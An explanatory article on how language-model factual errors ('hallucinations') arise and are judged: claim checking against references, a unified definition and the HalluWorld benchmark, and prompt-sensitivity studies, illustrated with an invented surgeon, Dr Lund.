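# What counts as an inaccurate answer from a language model, and when it does harm

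## How a language model produces a statement, and how one is checked

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use chatbots built on language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to ask about medicine, law, history and other people. Some of the answers are wrong. False or unsupported outputs are commonly called hallucinations, but researchers, regulators and courts do not agree on what makes an output inaccurate, so an answer that passes one test may fail another.

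An invented example shows why. Suppose that someone asks a chatbot about a surgeon, Dr Lund, and gets five statements back:

1. Dr Lund qualified in 2009.
2. She joined her clinic in 2015.
3. A tribunal found her guilty of malpractice in 2021.
4. She privately regrets the case.
5. She is among the region's best surgeons.

Dr Lund and the case are fictional. In the example, a public medical register confirms that she qualified in 2009. It lists 2016, not 2015, as the year she joined the clinic, and it records that the tribunal found her not guilty. Nobody can check what she privately regrets, and the last statement is a judgement that informed people could disagree about.

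### How the text comes about

Language models process text as tokens, which are often whole words or pieces of words. *Language Models* (2023), a guide for general readers by Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, describes the usual way to build a vocabulary of tokens. The method starts with single characters and keeps adding the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. The user supplies a prompt, which is the question together with its format and any instructions, and the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program then draws one token from that distribution, a step called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

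The second statement about Dr Lund includes a year, which we can treat as a single token for simplicity. After "She joined her clinic in", a model might give "2015" a probability of 40%, "2016" 35%, and other years the remaining 25%. If it answers the question a hundred times, about 35 answers will have the correct year, 2016, about 40 will have 2015, and about 25 will have another wrong year, but all of them will read equally well.

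A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt always yields the same answer. For Dr Lund that would mean the wrong year every time. But even temperature zero does not guarantee identical text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the company ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All thousand runs matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so this variation introduced no error. The texts differed because the load on the server varied. The number of requests a server handles together changes the order in which it adds numbers, which changes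 the rounding. When the company fixed the order of the additions, all thousand texts came out the same.

Commercial chatbots vary more, partly because many of them search the web before answering. In July 2026, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 200 prompts that call for a list, fifty times each for two countries (*Ask Again*, 2026). Two responses from the same chatbot to the same prompt named different first items 32% of the time. *Ask Again* measured agreement, not correctness, and notes that a stable answer can be wrong and an unstable one may rotate among several valid options. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first in every response, while Perplexity named the same three other sports each time.

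Rewording a question usually changes a language model's answer more than repeating it does. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared the two on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In pairs of answers from a small model, Qwen-3 8B, one answer was right and the other wrong 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same, and 17.2% of the time when it differed.

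Nothing in this process marks a sentence as fact, guess or fiction. Serrano and colleagues explain that the closest a model comes to storing a fact is a pattern in its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) of which words tend to follow which. The pattern for the year of the Declaration of Independence is strong, so the model produces "1776". When a pattern is weak, the model still produces a fluent continuation, but it may not be true. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, contrasts such errors with human misinformation because they involve no belief and no wish to deceive. Shao adds that chatbots often answer even when no credible ground truth exists, which is how a model could produce a sentence about Dr Lund's private regrets.

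In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

The same paper explains why models get facts of this sort wrong, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) set out the argument again in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. No pattern in other people's birthdays helps to predict Kalai's, and each person has 364 possible wrong dates and one right one. The result applies to a simplified setting, in which a model has been through only the first stage of training, next-word prediction on a large body of text. The model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the text. If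 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the text contains no errors. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The year a surgeon joined a clinic is much more like a birthday. Later stages of training reduce these errors, though Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests still reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

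There are still some signs of uncertainty inside the model. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers in its calculation, helped to predict whether an answer was correct. Another sign is disagreement between a model's answers when it is asked the same question more than once. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer 4,326 short factual questions twice, compare the two answers, and abstain (decline to answer, or say that they didn't know) if the answers disagreed. Every model gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Both methods take extra work, and an ordinary reader sees only the finished sentence, without these signs of uncertainty.

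### How a check works

Checking whether a model's statement is true requires comparing it with something outside the statement. Researchers usually split a model's answer into claims, choose a reference, compare each claim with the reference and give a verdict.

In *FACTSCORE* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues showed why answers need to be split into claims. They had chatbots write short biographies and found an average of 4.4 pieces of information in each ChatGPT sentence. In 40% of the sentences, some pieces had support and others did not, so a single mark for the whole sentence would have hidden the mixture. A claim is the smallest part of an answer that can be true or false by itself. The instructions for checkers in *CLATTER* (2025) are stricter, requiring that a claim can be verified against the document and cannot be divided into smaller factual units with distinct truth values.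 By that standard, even the malpractice statement could be split into one claim that there was a case in 2021 (true) and another about its outcome (false). How finely to split an answer is partly a matter of choice, and the five statements about Dr Lund can stand as five claims.

After a claim is separated from the surrounding text, it may need some context restored. A checker can't verify "She joined her clinic in 2015" without knowing who "she" is. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) treats adding this information, such as replacing "she" with "Dr Lund", as a separate step from decomposition, called decontextualization. Careless splitting can also change a claim's meaning. For example, shortening "a patient alleged that Dr Lund falsified a record" to "Dr Lund falsified a record" turns a true report of an allegation into an accusation. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) count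 such changes in meaning among the main weaknesses of automatic checking. Their system uses the full sentence throughout and examines its parts separately only when the sentence is complex.

The reference is whatever the checker compares the claim with, such as a document, a database, a register or web search results. Min and colleagues used the English Wikipedia, and checked whether it supported each claim, not whether the claim was true. The two can differ. Among thirty claims by Perplexity that annotators had marked as unsupported, they found one where a Wikipedia passage was wrong and conflicted with Wikipedia's own table. In seven more, the problem was usually that Wikipedia didn't include the information. For instance, Perplexity wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan gave money to charities, which his Wikipedia page did not mention.

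A third verdict is needed because a reference may not settle whether a claim is true or false. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the three verdicts in its instructions for a model that checks claims. The evidence supports a claim if it contains the claim or allows one to infer it, and refutes a claim if it contradicts it or shows it to be false. If it does neither, or permits no definite conclusion, the verdict is "not enough info". If the reference is correct, these verdicts amount to true, false and unknown. Checked against the medical register, the claim about Dr Lund's qualification is true, the claims about her starting year and the guilty verdict are false, and the claim about her private regret is unknown. The remark about the region's best surgeons might not be checked at all, since the system built by Wang and colleagues first filters out subjective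 comments. A statement that no available reference shows to be true or false is unverifiable, and how to score such statements is disputed.

AI companies now use other models for much of this checking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes using a grading model with web access to look for factual errors in answers to difficult prompts. It reports both the percentage of claims with an error and the percentage of responses with at least one. Whether a checker counts claims or whole responses can change which model looks better. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of models from 2024 and 2025, 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% of GPT-4o's. But 22.0% of o3's responses had at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 20.6% of GPT-4o's. This may be partly because o3 made more claims per response, which gave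 it more chances to make a serious mistake.

### False answers and unfaithful answers

An answer is false if it conflicts with the facts, and unfaithful if it conflicts with a document that the user supplied or adds something the document does not support. An answer can be one without the other. For example, if the user pastes in the clinic's web page, which wrongly says Dr Lund arrived in 2015 instead of 2016, and asks for a summary, a summary that repeats 2015 is false but faithful, while one that gives 2016 is true but unfaithful.

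Which fault matters depends on the task. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract wants to know what the contract says, including its mistakes, whereas someone choosing a surgeon wants the facts. *CLATTER* tests only for faithfulness. If the document neither supports nor contradicts some part of a claim, the whole claim counts as unsupported, even if it is true. Researchers also distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. Kalai and colleagues give an intrinsic example in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered two or three in ten separate trials, although the word was in the prompt and has only one. Formal definitions of hallucination make these distinctions differently.

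### What makes Dr Lund's case hard

The false statements about Dr Lund differ only slightly from true ones. Her starting year is wrong by one digit, and the malpractice statement lacks the word "not". Real errors are often this small. In ten of the thirty unsupported claims that Min and colleagues examined, a word, number or name contradicted a single sentence in Wikipedia. For example, Perplexity generated the claim that the baseball player Eric Hacker had been the International League's Pitcher of the Year, when he had been its Pitcher of the Week.

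Checking words and digits more carefully would not settle the last two statements, for different reasons. Dr Lund either regrets the case or does not, but only she knows. Whether she is among the region's best surgeons depends on the standard used, and a checker would have to choose one before looking anything up. Min and colleagues picked biographies because they expected few debatable statements in them, yet five of the thirty claims were subjective. In one, Perplexity had repeated a journalist's praise of the actor Chadwick Boseman as fact.

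Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Hardly anyone would suffer from the wrong year, but a false finding of malpractice could lose Dr Lund her patients and her job. A score that simply adds up claims counts each of these as one false claim, and Min and colleagues list equal weight for every fact among the assumptions of their method. An error's severity is how bad the consequences are if someone believes it and acts on it. Severity depends on the setting as well as the statement. Kalai and colleagues observe that an invented meaning for an acronym is less harmful than an invented capacity limit for an elevator.

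Professionals judge the accuracy of an answer in roughly five ways. Many researchers who test models call an output inaccurate when it contradicts a stated reference. Others hold that an answer is accurate only if the model still gives it when the question is reworded. Under data protection law, the accuracy of personal data depends on the purpose they are used for. Defamation law starts from how a reader would understand the words. Some critics consider factual accuracy too narrow a standard, because an answer with no false claims can still mislead.

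## The view that an output is inaccurate when it contradicts a stated reference

Suppose a user gives a chatbot a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and asks where Holmes lives. The chatbot replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show how researchers' definitions of hallucination conflict. Someone who studies summaries might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies question answering might not, because the reply is true.

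Liu and colleagues argue that both researchers apply the same rule but check the reply against different references. Under this rule, an output is a hallucination when it makes at least one claim that is false according to a stated reference. Once the researchers state that one is using the passage and the other the real world, they no longer disagree. Similarly, a report that some technique reduces hallucinations by 40% is hard to interpret without the reference, because readers can't tell what fell or whether it would also fall in a different task.

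### How the word came to cover any false output

The term "hallucination" first referred to bad translations. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) used it for translations "completely untethered from the source material". Such a translation was wrong because the original sentence meant something else, even if the translated sentence was true.

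*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020) divides hallucinations in summaries into intrinsic and extrinsic ones. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source document, as when one system used terms from an article to wrongly call someone a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds something the document does not contain, such as the name "Nigel" or the year "2016" in summaries of the same article. Extrinsic additions can be true, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji et al., 2022) suggests that correct ones could improve summaries.

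When people began asking language models questions without supplying a document, researchers had no source text to compare the answers with. Many then used "hallucination" for any fluent statement that is factually wrong. Others still defined it more narrowly, as a conflict with a reference, but chose a different reference. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests by Bang and colleagues, checks for extrinsic hallucinations against the model's training data and treats factual accuracy as a separate matter. By that standard, a model that repeats a mistake from its training data is wrong but does not hallucinate. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) similarly judges hallucination only against the evidence that the model was supposed to use, and says that judging factual accuracy requires an outside authority.

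### The definition step by step

Liu and colleagues try to cover all these uses with one definition. Its main part is the reference world model, W, which is whatever the checker treats as correct, such as a document, a database, a set of clinical guidelines or a computer simulation. Formally, W = (S, H, R), where S is the set of possible states of the world, H is the set of possible histories (such as instructions and earlier messages), and R is a set of rules about which states and histories can occur together. In chess, a state is a position on the board, a history is the list of moves that led to it, and the rules are the rules of chess.

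The view function, V, picks out the part of W available to the model when it answers. A chess program might give the model the whole board or only the list of moves. If a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and the model cannot search the web, it has access to none of the reference and has to rely on its training. If it names Haruki Murakami instead of Jon Fosse, the answer is still false. The limited view helps explain the error, and a search tool might prevent it by widening the view.

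The conflict policy, P, determines which source takes precedence when sources disagree. The chatbot's reply is false if the passage about Holmes takes precedence over general knowledge, and true if general knowledge does.

The truth function, T, marks each claim as true, false or unknown. An output y is a hallucination if and only if T marks at least one claim in its set of claims, C(y), as false. Because one false claim is enough, long answers are more likely to be hallucinations. An unknown claim does not make an output a hallucination, though scoring systems differ in how they treat unknown claims.

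The truth of a claim can depend on earlier events, which a fixed list of correct answers cannot account for. For example, whether a character in a game can see an object may depend on whether the character has picked up a lamp or opened a door. A fixed list would be simpler, and the definition allows for one as a special case.

In one worked example, a news article reports that an invented company, TechCorp, had quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion analysts had expected, and that its chief executive, Jane Smith, blamed supply problems in Southeast Asia. A model's summary gives the correct revenue but says that TechCorp beat expectations and that Smith praised its strong performance. The article is the reference, the model can see all of it, and no outside knowledge may override it. Liu and colleagues mark the revenue claim as true and the other two as false, so the summary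 is a hallucination.

The verdict on Smith's praise is debatable. The article gives her explanation for the shortfall but does not say that she had no praise for the company. Liu and colleagues treat the claim that she praised it as contradicting the article, while a stricter checker might have answered "unknown". One of their rules for this example supports their verdict. Under that rule, the article is a complete description of the events, so anything it leaves out did not happen.

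### Dr Lund's case under three references

The choice of reference and the rule about completeness can both change the verdict on the five statements about Dr Lund. Suppose a checker first uses the medical register, then the clinic's web page, which wrongly gives 2015 as the year she arrived and contains no other information about her. In the last column, the checker treats the same page as complete.

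| Statement | Medical register | Clinic's page | Clinic's page, treated as complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| She qualified in 2009 | True | Unknown | False |
| She joined the clinic in 2015 | False | True | True |
| A tribunal found her guilty | False | Unknown | False |
| She privately regrets the case | Unknown | Unknown | False |
| She is among the region's best surgeons | Unknown | Unknown | False |

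The answer is a hallucination when checked against the register, which contradicts the starting year and the guilty verdict. The clinic's page does not mention the tribunal, so the answer is not a hallucination when checked against that page, even though it accuses a surgeon of malpractice. Treating the page as complete would make the accusation count as false, but also the true statement about her qualification. If the chatbot had both sources, whether 2015 was an error would depend on the conflict policy.

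The table also shows what must be added to fit older definitions into the new one. Maynez and colleagues count an unsupported detail in a summary as a hallucination. Under the unified definition, the same detail is unknown unless the designer adds the rule that the source document is complete.

### Errors that are not hallucinations

Liu and colleagues distinguish hallucinations from other mistakes. In another of their examples, a user tells an AI agent, a program that can take actions by itself, to click "Submit" on a payment form. The form has only two buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". An agent that says it will click the Submit button hallucinates, because there is no such button. If it described both buttons correctly and then clicked "Cancel", it would have made a planning mistake.

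Liu and colleagues also want to exclude cases in which a model has signs of uncertainty but has learned in training to sound confident. Although they describe hallucination as a fault in the model's picture of the world, their formal rule applies only to the claims in the output, so it does not exclude these cases. A false birthday is false whether or not the model was guessing. They themselves write that a model with an excellent internal representation of the world could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements.

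### HalluWorld

Most references are incomplete, so the truth of many claims is unknown. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this problem by testing models on artificial worlds in which a program can determine the truth. Its benchmark (a standard set of test questions) has three parts.

The first has 33 small grid-based game levels, with 839 questions about keys, doors, fires and floods. The program tracks where everything is. Some levels include notice boards with false information, and under the conflict policy, the model's own observations override the boards.

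The second part has 350 questions about chess. The positions come from real puzzles, usually followed by 14 random legal moves so that a model can't rely on familiar games. A chess engine computes the answers. In one question, the model has to count the captured black pieces from a list of moves, without seeing the board.

The third part has 529 questions about recorded sessions in which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, tried to complete software tasks by typing commands into a terminal. The reference answers are less reliable here than in the other two parts because another model, GPT-5.4, wrote both the questions and the answers from records of the commands and files. GPT-5.4 also rated how clear each answer was. The scoring followed fixed rules.

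The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for six of the models. Newer models have since overtaken them. The chess figures come from the version without misleading extra information.

| Model | Grid | Chess | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| o3 | 6.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with extended reasoning | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 44.5% | 56.5% |
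| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 62.9% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.1% | 62.9% | 51.8% |

The gaps between models are partly due to the set-up. In the terminal test, models that reason at length before answering could use up to 16,384 tokens, while the others could use up to 256.

The strongest models were good at describing what was visible and much worse at predicting what would happen next. On the grid, GPT-5.5 got 0.4% of questions about visible objects wrong, but 25.3% of questions about cause and effect. Extra reasoning did not reliably help, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on the cause-and-effect questions from 20.1% to 25.2%. Conflicting information also caused errors. GPT-5.5's error rate on the chess questions rose from 0.3% to 4.0% when they came with a text description of the board that had two pieces swapped, although the correct board was still visible.

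We may not learn much from these results about open questions, such as whether a surgeon is good. Even within HalluWorld, a model's performance in one world is a poor guide to its performance in another. Kimi K2.6 made fewer errors than GPT-4o on the grid and in chess, but more in the terminal. On questions that test whether a model recognises the limits of its evidence, GPT-5.5 got 0.1% wrong on the grid but 23.1% wrong in the more realistic terminal sessions.

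Liu and colleagues accept that open-ended questions have no complete reference. They recommend using a limited reference with a fixed version, such as a copy of Wikipedia from a particular date. A checker can then say whether an answer agrees with that copy, though agreement doesn't prove that the answer is true.

### Who chooses the reference

The designer of a test chooses its reference. The unified definition only requires designers to state their choice and offers no way to tell a good choice from a bad one. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) compared two criteria on 900 answers from three small models and found that even stating the choice would be an improvement.

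Each question came with short reference answers. A model's answer fails the faithfulness criterion if it includes anything the reference answers do not support, but it fails the factual criterion only if it contradicts them or makes a specific false claim. If the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "Paris, which lies on the Seine", the answer is factually correct but unfaithful.

A human annotator applied the factual criterion to all 900 answers, consulting outside sources where necessary, and found hallucinations in 153 of the 300 answers from Mistral-7B. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, flagged 297 of those 300 answers under the faithfulness criterion and 176 under the factual one. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 163 under the faithfulness criterion and 157 under the factual one. The two judges had the same instructions and references, but GPT-5.4 applied the faithfulness criterion far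 more strictly.

These results support the demand for explicit definitions, but they also show that naming the reference is not enough. The reference answers stayed the same, but the judge's treatment of claims they did not mention changed, so a designer also has to state the rule for judging such claims.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, proposes defining an output as a hallucination if its probability, given the input and external information, is below a threshold. Someone still has to choose both the external information and the threshold.

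### References that conflict or go out of date

A reference can be wrong by the time someone uses it. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined questions with changing answers from five popular benchmarks. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers to these questions no longer matched what a web search found. One benchmark from 2023 still gave China as the world's most populous country, so a model that correctly answered "India" would be marked wrong. On another benchmark, GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer to 24% of the time-sensitive questions. These percentages may be somewhat off because the automatic search was right in only about 90% of the cases that people checked.

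References can also contradict themselves. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, took 700 random facts from the English Wikipedia and used an AI system to search the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. The system flagged 44 facts, and human checkers confirmed 23 of them, which is 3.3% of the 700. This is a minimum, since the system may have missed some.

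Such contradictions affect tests that use Wikipedia as their reference. Semnani and colleagues also studied FEVEROUS, a collection of claims for testing fact-checking systems, and found that the verdict on 7.3% of the claims it labels as supported depends on which Wikipedia article the checker reads. One such claim concerns François de Bourbon-Montpensier, who became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. A Wikipedia table wrongly dates the title to 1492, the year of his birth. In a separate set of contradictions, more than half involved numbers, and 42% of those were off by one, like Dr Lund's starting year.

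Liu and colleagues reply that people who test models already choose between conflicting sources, usually without saying so. They admit that the choice can be subjective, and ask designers to state it so that others can interpret the results. They leave references that change over time to future work. Their reply is useful to researchers who want to compare scores. It is less useful to someone asking a chatbot about the world today, because an answer can match an old copy of Wikipedia and still be out of date.

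### Splitting the answer into claims

The definition also assumes that a checker can turn an answer into a set of claims. Liu and colleagues let the designer choose the method, but say it should preserve how certain the answer sounds. For example, "Dr Lund probably joined in 2015" is a different claim from "Dr Lund joined in 2015". They count a probability as a testable claim only when the model gives a definite figure, such as 70%.

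*DecMetrics* (2025) points out that dividing the same text into more or fewer claims changes the percentage that are correct. This affects Liu and colleagues' rule less than a percentage score, because a false claim remains when the answer is cut into smaller pieces. A split that changes a claim's meaning can distort either result. Some sentences also have more than one reading, and *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) notes that most extraction methods either ignore the ambiguity or assume context will resolve it.

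Automatic splitting can work well on straightforward text. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the original answer, and another 13 needed more context to make sense. The answers were biographies and texts on subjects such as science and geography, which probably contain fewer ambiguous sentences than a legal or medical opinion.

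Even after an answer is split into claims, not everyone agrees that one false claim makes the answer a hallucination. In *HalluScore* (2026), another benchmark, an answer with some inaccurate information can still be labelled "no hallucination", with the inaccurate part marked separately.

### Rival accounts of hallucination

Liu and colleagues respond to three other views, one of which is that hallucination is mainly a failure to admit uncertainty. They attribute this view to Kalai and colleagues, who argue that most tests reward guessing. In *Position: Hallucinations Undermine Trust*, Geva Pipek (2026) makes the related argument that models have become more accurate mostly by storing more facts, not by getting better at distinguishing questions they can answer correctly from those they can't.

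Liu and colleagues respond with the example of an agent whose internal picture of a web page lacks the Submit button. A cautious agent would say it was unsure how to continue, so it would not hallucinate, but it would not complete the task either. This is a good argument that admitting uncertainty is not enough to make a system useful. It does not refute the view that better-judged uncertainty would stop hallucinations, because the cautious agent does not hallucinate under Liu and colleagues' own definition.

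Another view is that models hallucinate because they lack access to the right information, and that the solution is to let them look it up. Liu and colleagues agree that this often helps, and explain it as a change to the view function. But a model can still misread a document or fail to resolve a conflict between two documents, and some questions require inference, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled.

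The last, practical objection is that engineers may not need a shared definition, because they already have separate methods for improving summaries, factual answers and agents. Liu and colleagues reply that a shared definition helps to predict where a method will work. Looking things up should help when the reference is a collection of documents, but do little when it is the state of a running program. The shared definition also explains how a model can become more faithful in its summaries while getting more facts wrong, since summaries and facts are checked against different references.

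HalluWorld provides some evidence that it is useful to separate the parts of the definition. On the grid, GPT-4o-mini gave wrong answers 18.8% of the time when given the scene as a list of objects, and 39.5% when given a map drawn in text characters. The two formats did not cover exactly the same levels, but Liu and colleagues found that some kinds of question became much harder in map form while others hardly changed. An engineer who saw only the overall error rate might try to retrain the model, even though changing the input format would remove many of the errors.

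## The view that an answer is accurate only if it survives rewording of the question

Suppose two patients ask a chatbot when Dr Lund joined her clinic. One types "When did Dr Lund join the clinic?" and gets the right year, 2016. The other types "What year did Dr Lund start at the clinic?" and gets 2015. A checker with the medical register would mark the first answer true and the second false. But the first patient was lucky, because a slight rewording of the question would have produced the wrong year.

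Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, class an answer as random if a trivial change to the prompt changes the fact in it. They argue that such an answer deserves the same caution whether it is correct or incorrect, though they do not call a correct one false. They object to tests that ask each question in only one way, because those tests give a model credit for correct answers that depend on the exact prompt.

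### How to measure consistency

Ganesh and colleagues use multiple-choice questions because it is easy to see whether two choices are the same. They ask a model each question in several formats, for example with the options in a different order. A benchmark shows prompt multiplicity if the model's choice on at least one question differs between two formats. In symbols, G(pᵢ(x)) ≠ G(pⱼ(x)) for some question x and some pair of formats pᵢ and pⱼ, where G(pᵢ(x)) is the option that the model G chooses when x is in format pᵢ.

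Ambiguity, α, is the share of the benchmark's n questions whose answer changes at least once:

α = (1/n) Σₖ maxᵢ,ⱼ 1[G(pᵢ(xₖ)) ≠ G(pⱼ(xₖ))]

The term 1[...] equals 1 if two formats get different answers and 0 otherwise. The formula takes the maximum over all pairs, so a question counts as inconsistent even if only one answer in fifty differs from the rest.

Self-consistency, SC, applies to a single question. It is the probability that two randomly chosen formats get the same answer:

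SC(x) = 1 − Prob[G(pᵢ(x)) ≠ G(pⱼ(x))]

The table shows invented results for three questions about Dr Lund, each asked in five formats.

| Question | Answers in the five formats | Self-consistency | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did she qualify? | 2009, 2009, 2009, 2009, 2009 | 1.0 | Prompt-agnostic factuality |
| When did she join the clinic? | 2016, 2016, 2015, 2016, 2016 | 0.6 | Randomness |
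| What did the tribunal find? | Guilty, guilty, guilty, guilty, guilty | 1.0 | Prompt-agnostic error |

Five formats make ten pairs. The model gives 2016 as the year she joined the clinic in four of the five formats, so six of the ten pairs match and self-consistency is 0.6. The answer to one question in three changes between formats, so the ambiguity of this small test is 1/3.

The last column depends on a threshold, which Ganesh and colleagues set at 0.8. An answer with a self-consistency of at least 0.8 is prompt-agnostic, meaning that it hardly depends on the prompt. A correct one counts as prompt-agnostic factuality, and a wrong one as a prompt-agnostic error. Answers below 0.8 count as randomness. With five formats, one different answer puts a question below the threshold. With fifty, a split of 45 to 5 would still pass, at 0.82.

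### Persistent errors, random errors and their harms

A persistent error and a random one would look the same on an ordinary test. Ganesh and colleagues give the example of a question about a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant and may have Lyme disease. Llama3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct gave the same wrong answer. When the researchers shuffled the options, Llama3-8B switched between answers, while Llama3-8B-Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy.

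Ganesh and colleagues assign different harms to random and persistent errors. Random errors produce conflicting answers, which can confuse even an expert and erode trust. They also let someone with an agenda try different prompts until the model gives the answer they want. Persistent errors mislead people in critical situations and spread misinformation, because everyone who asks gets the same falsehood. The researchers infer these harms from the pattern of answers and did not study any users.

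Developers can detect random errors by measuring the model's uncertainty, but to address persistent errors they may need to remove unreliable training data or check answers against an outside source.

### The experiment

Ganesh and colleagues tested sixteen models from six families on eight benchmarks. For TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, they used fifty orders of the six example questions and answers that come before each question. For Med-HALT, a set of medical exam questions, they shuffled the options in twenty ways. In the main experiment, they reworded the text only for Wiki-FACTOR, which is based on Wikipedia, using a program that produced ten paraphrases. They did not check that these paraphrases kept the original meaning.

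The table gives results for four of the larger models. Accuracy is the average over all formats.

| Model | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ambiguity | Med-HALT accuracy | Med-HALT ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 39.3% | 17.1% | 34.6% | 31.0% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 33.0% | 21.8% | 34.8% | 60.5% |
| OPT-30B | 22.6% | 23.4% | 28.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20.1% | 22.9% | 29.0% | 52.3% |

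On Med-HALT, the accuracy of Llama2-13B-Chat had a standard deviation of only 0.42 percentage points across formats, yet the model's choice changed at least once on 60.5% of the questions. Accuracy can stay nearly the same when a new format makes some right answers wrong and about as many wrong answers right. Only four of the sixteen models combined a standard deviation below 0.5 points with changed choices on more than half the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct was about as accurate as Llama2-13B-Chat but changed its answer on only 31.0% of the questions.

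On TruthfulQA most errors were persistent. Llama3-8B-Instruct consistently answered that Rosa Parks was the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier, but Parks's story is much better known. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that the model learned the popular version from the web. TruthfulQA's designers chose questions that have popular but false answers like this one.

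On TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, models that were 25–30% accurate consistently answered only about 15–20% of the questions correctly. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that ordinary scores overstate what a model can reliably get right.

Some of the randomness on Med-HALT may come from the questions. Several refer to images that the benchmark does not include. One asks about the size of "the following lesion", which no model could answer reliably without the image, and Llama3-8B-Instruct switched between four possible codes for it. Many models also scored close to chance. With four or five options, blind guessing would get 20–25% right, and several models scored around 28%.

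### Detectors and retrieval

Random and persistent errors may need different remedies, so we need to know which kind existing tools can find. Ganesh and colleagues examined four simple hallucination detectors. One uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, and another asks the model whether its own answer is correct. For each model, the researchers compared each detector's average scores on right and wrong answers, then its averages on stable and unstable ones.

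Ganesh and colleagues tested four detectors on three benchmarks, which gave twelve comparisons between stable and unstable answers and twelve between right and wrong ones. Scores differed significantly (p < 0.05) in eleven of the stability comparisons but only six of the correctness comparisons. On TruthfulQA, none of the four detectors distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The paper concludes that detectors detect consistency, not correctness. That is too strong, since half the correctness comparisons did show a difference, and the study tested only basic detectors that rely on the model's uncertainty. But it makes sense that such a detector would miss a false belief that is common on the web, because the model shows no uncertainty about it.

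Retrieval, in which a search program finds a relevant passage and puts it in the prompt, has a mixed effect on consistency. When Ganesh and colleagues added it, more answers became consistently correct, but many persistent errors turned into random ones. The search matched keywords, so different paraphrases of a question could bring up different documents. For Llama3-8B-Instruct on Wiki-FACTOR, they did so on 73% of the questions with random answers and 27% of those with consistently correct answers.

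One question concerned Tarracino, a bar owner who retired in 1989. Without retrieval, the model nearly always chose an answer that put the retirement in 1992, and its self-consistency was 0.82. With retrieval, some paraphrases brought up a document with the right year, and the model then chose correctly. Self-consistency fell to 0.45, but people asking the question would have been more likely to get the right year.

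### Evidence from newer models

The models in this experiment date from 2021 to 2024 and are small, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. They also chose from a list of options, whereas people usually ask chatbots open questions. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether current systems are as sensitive to the prompt.

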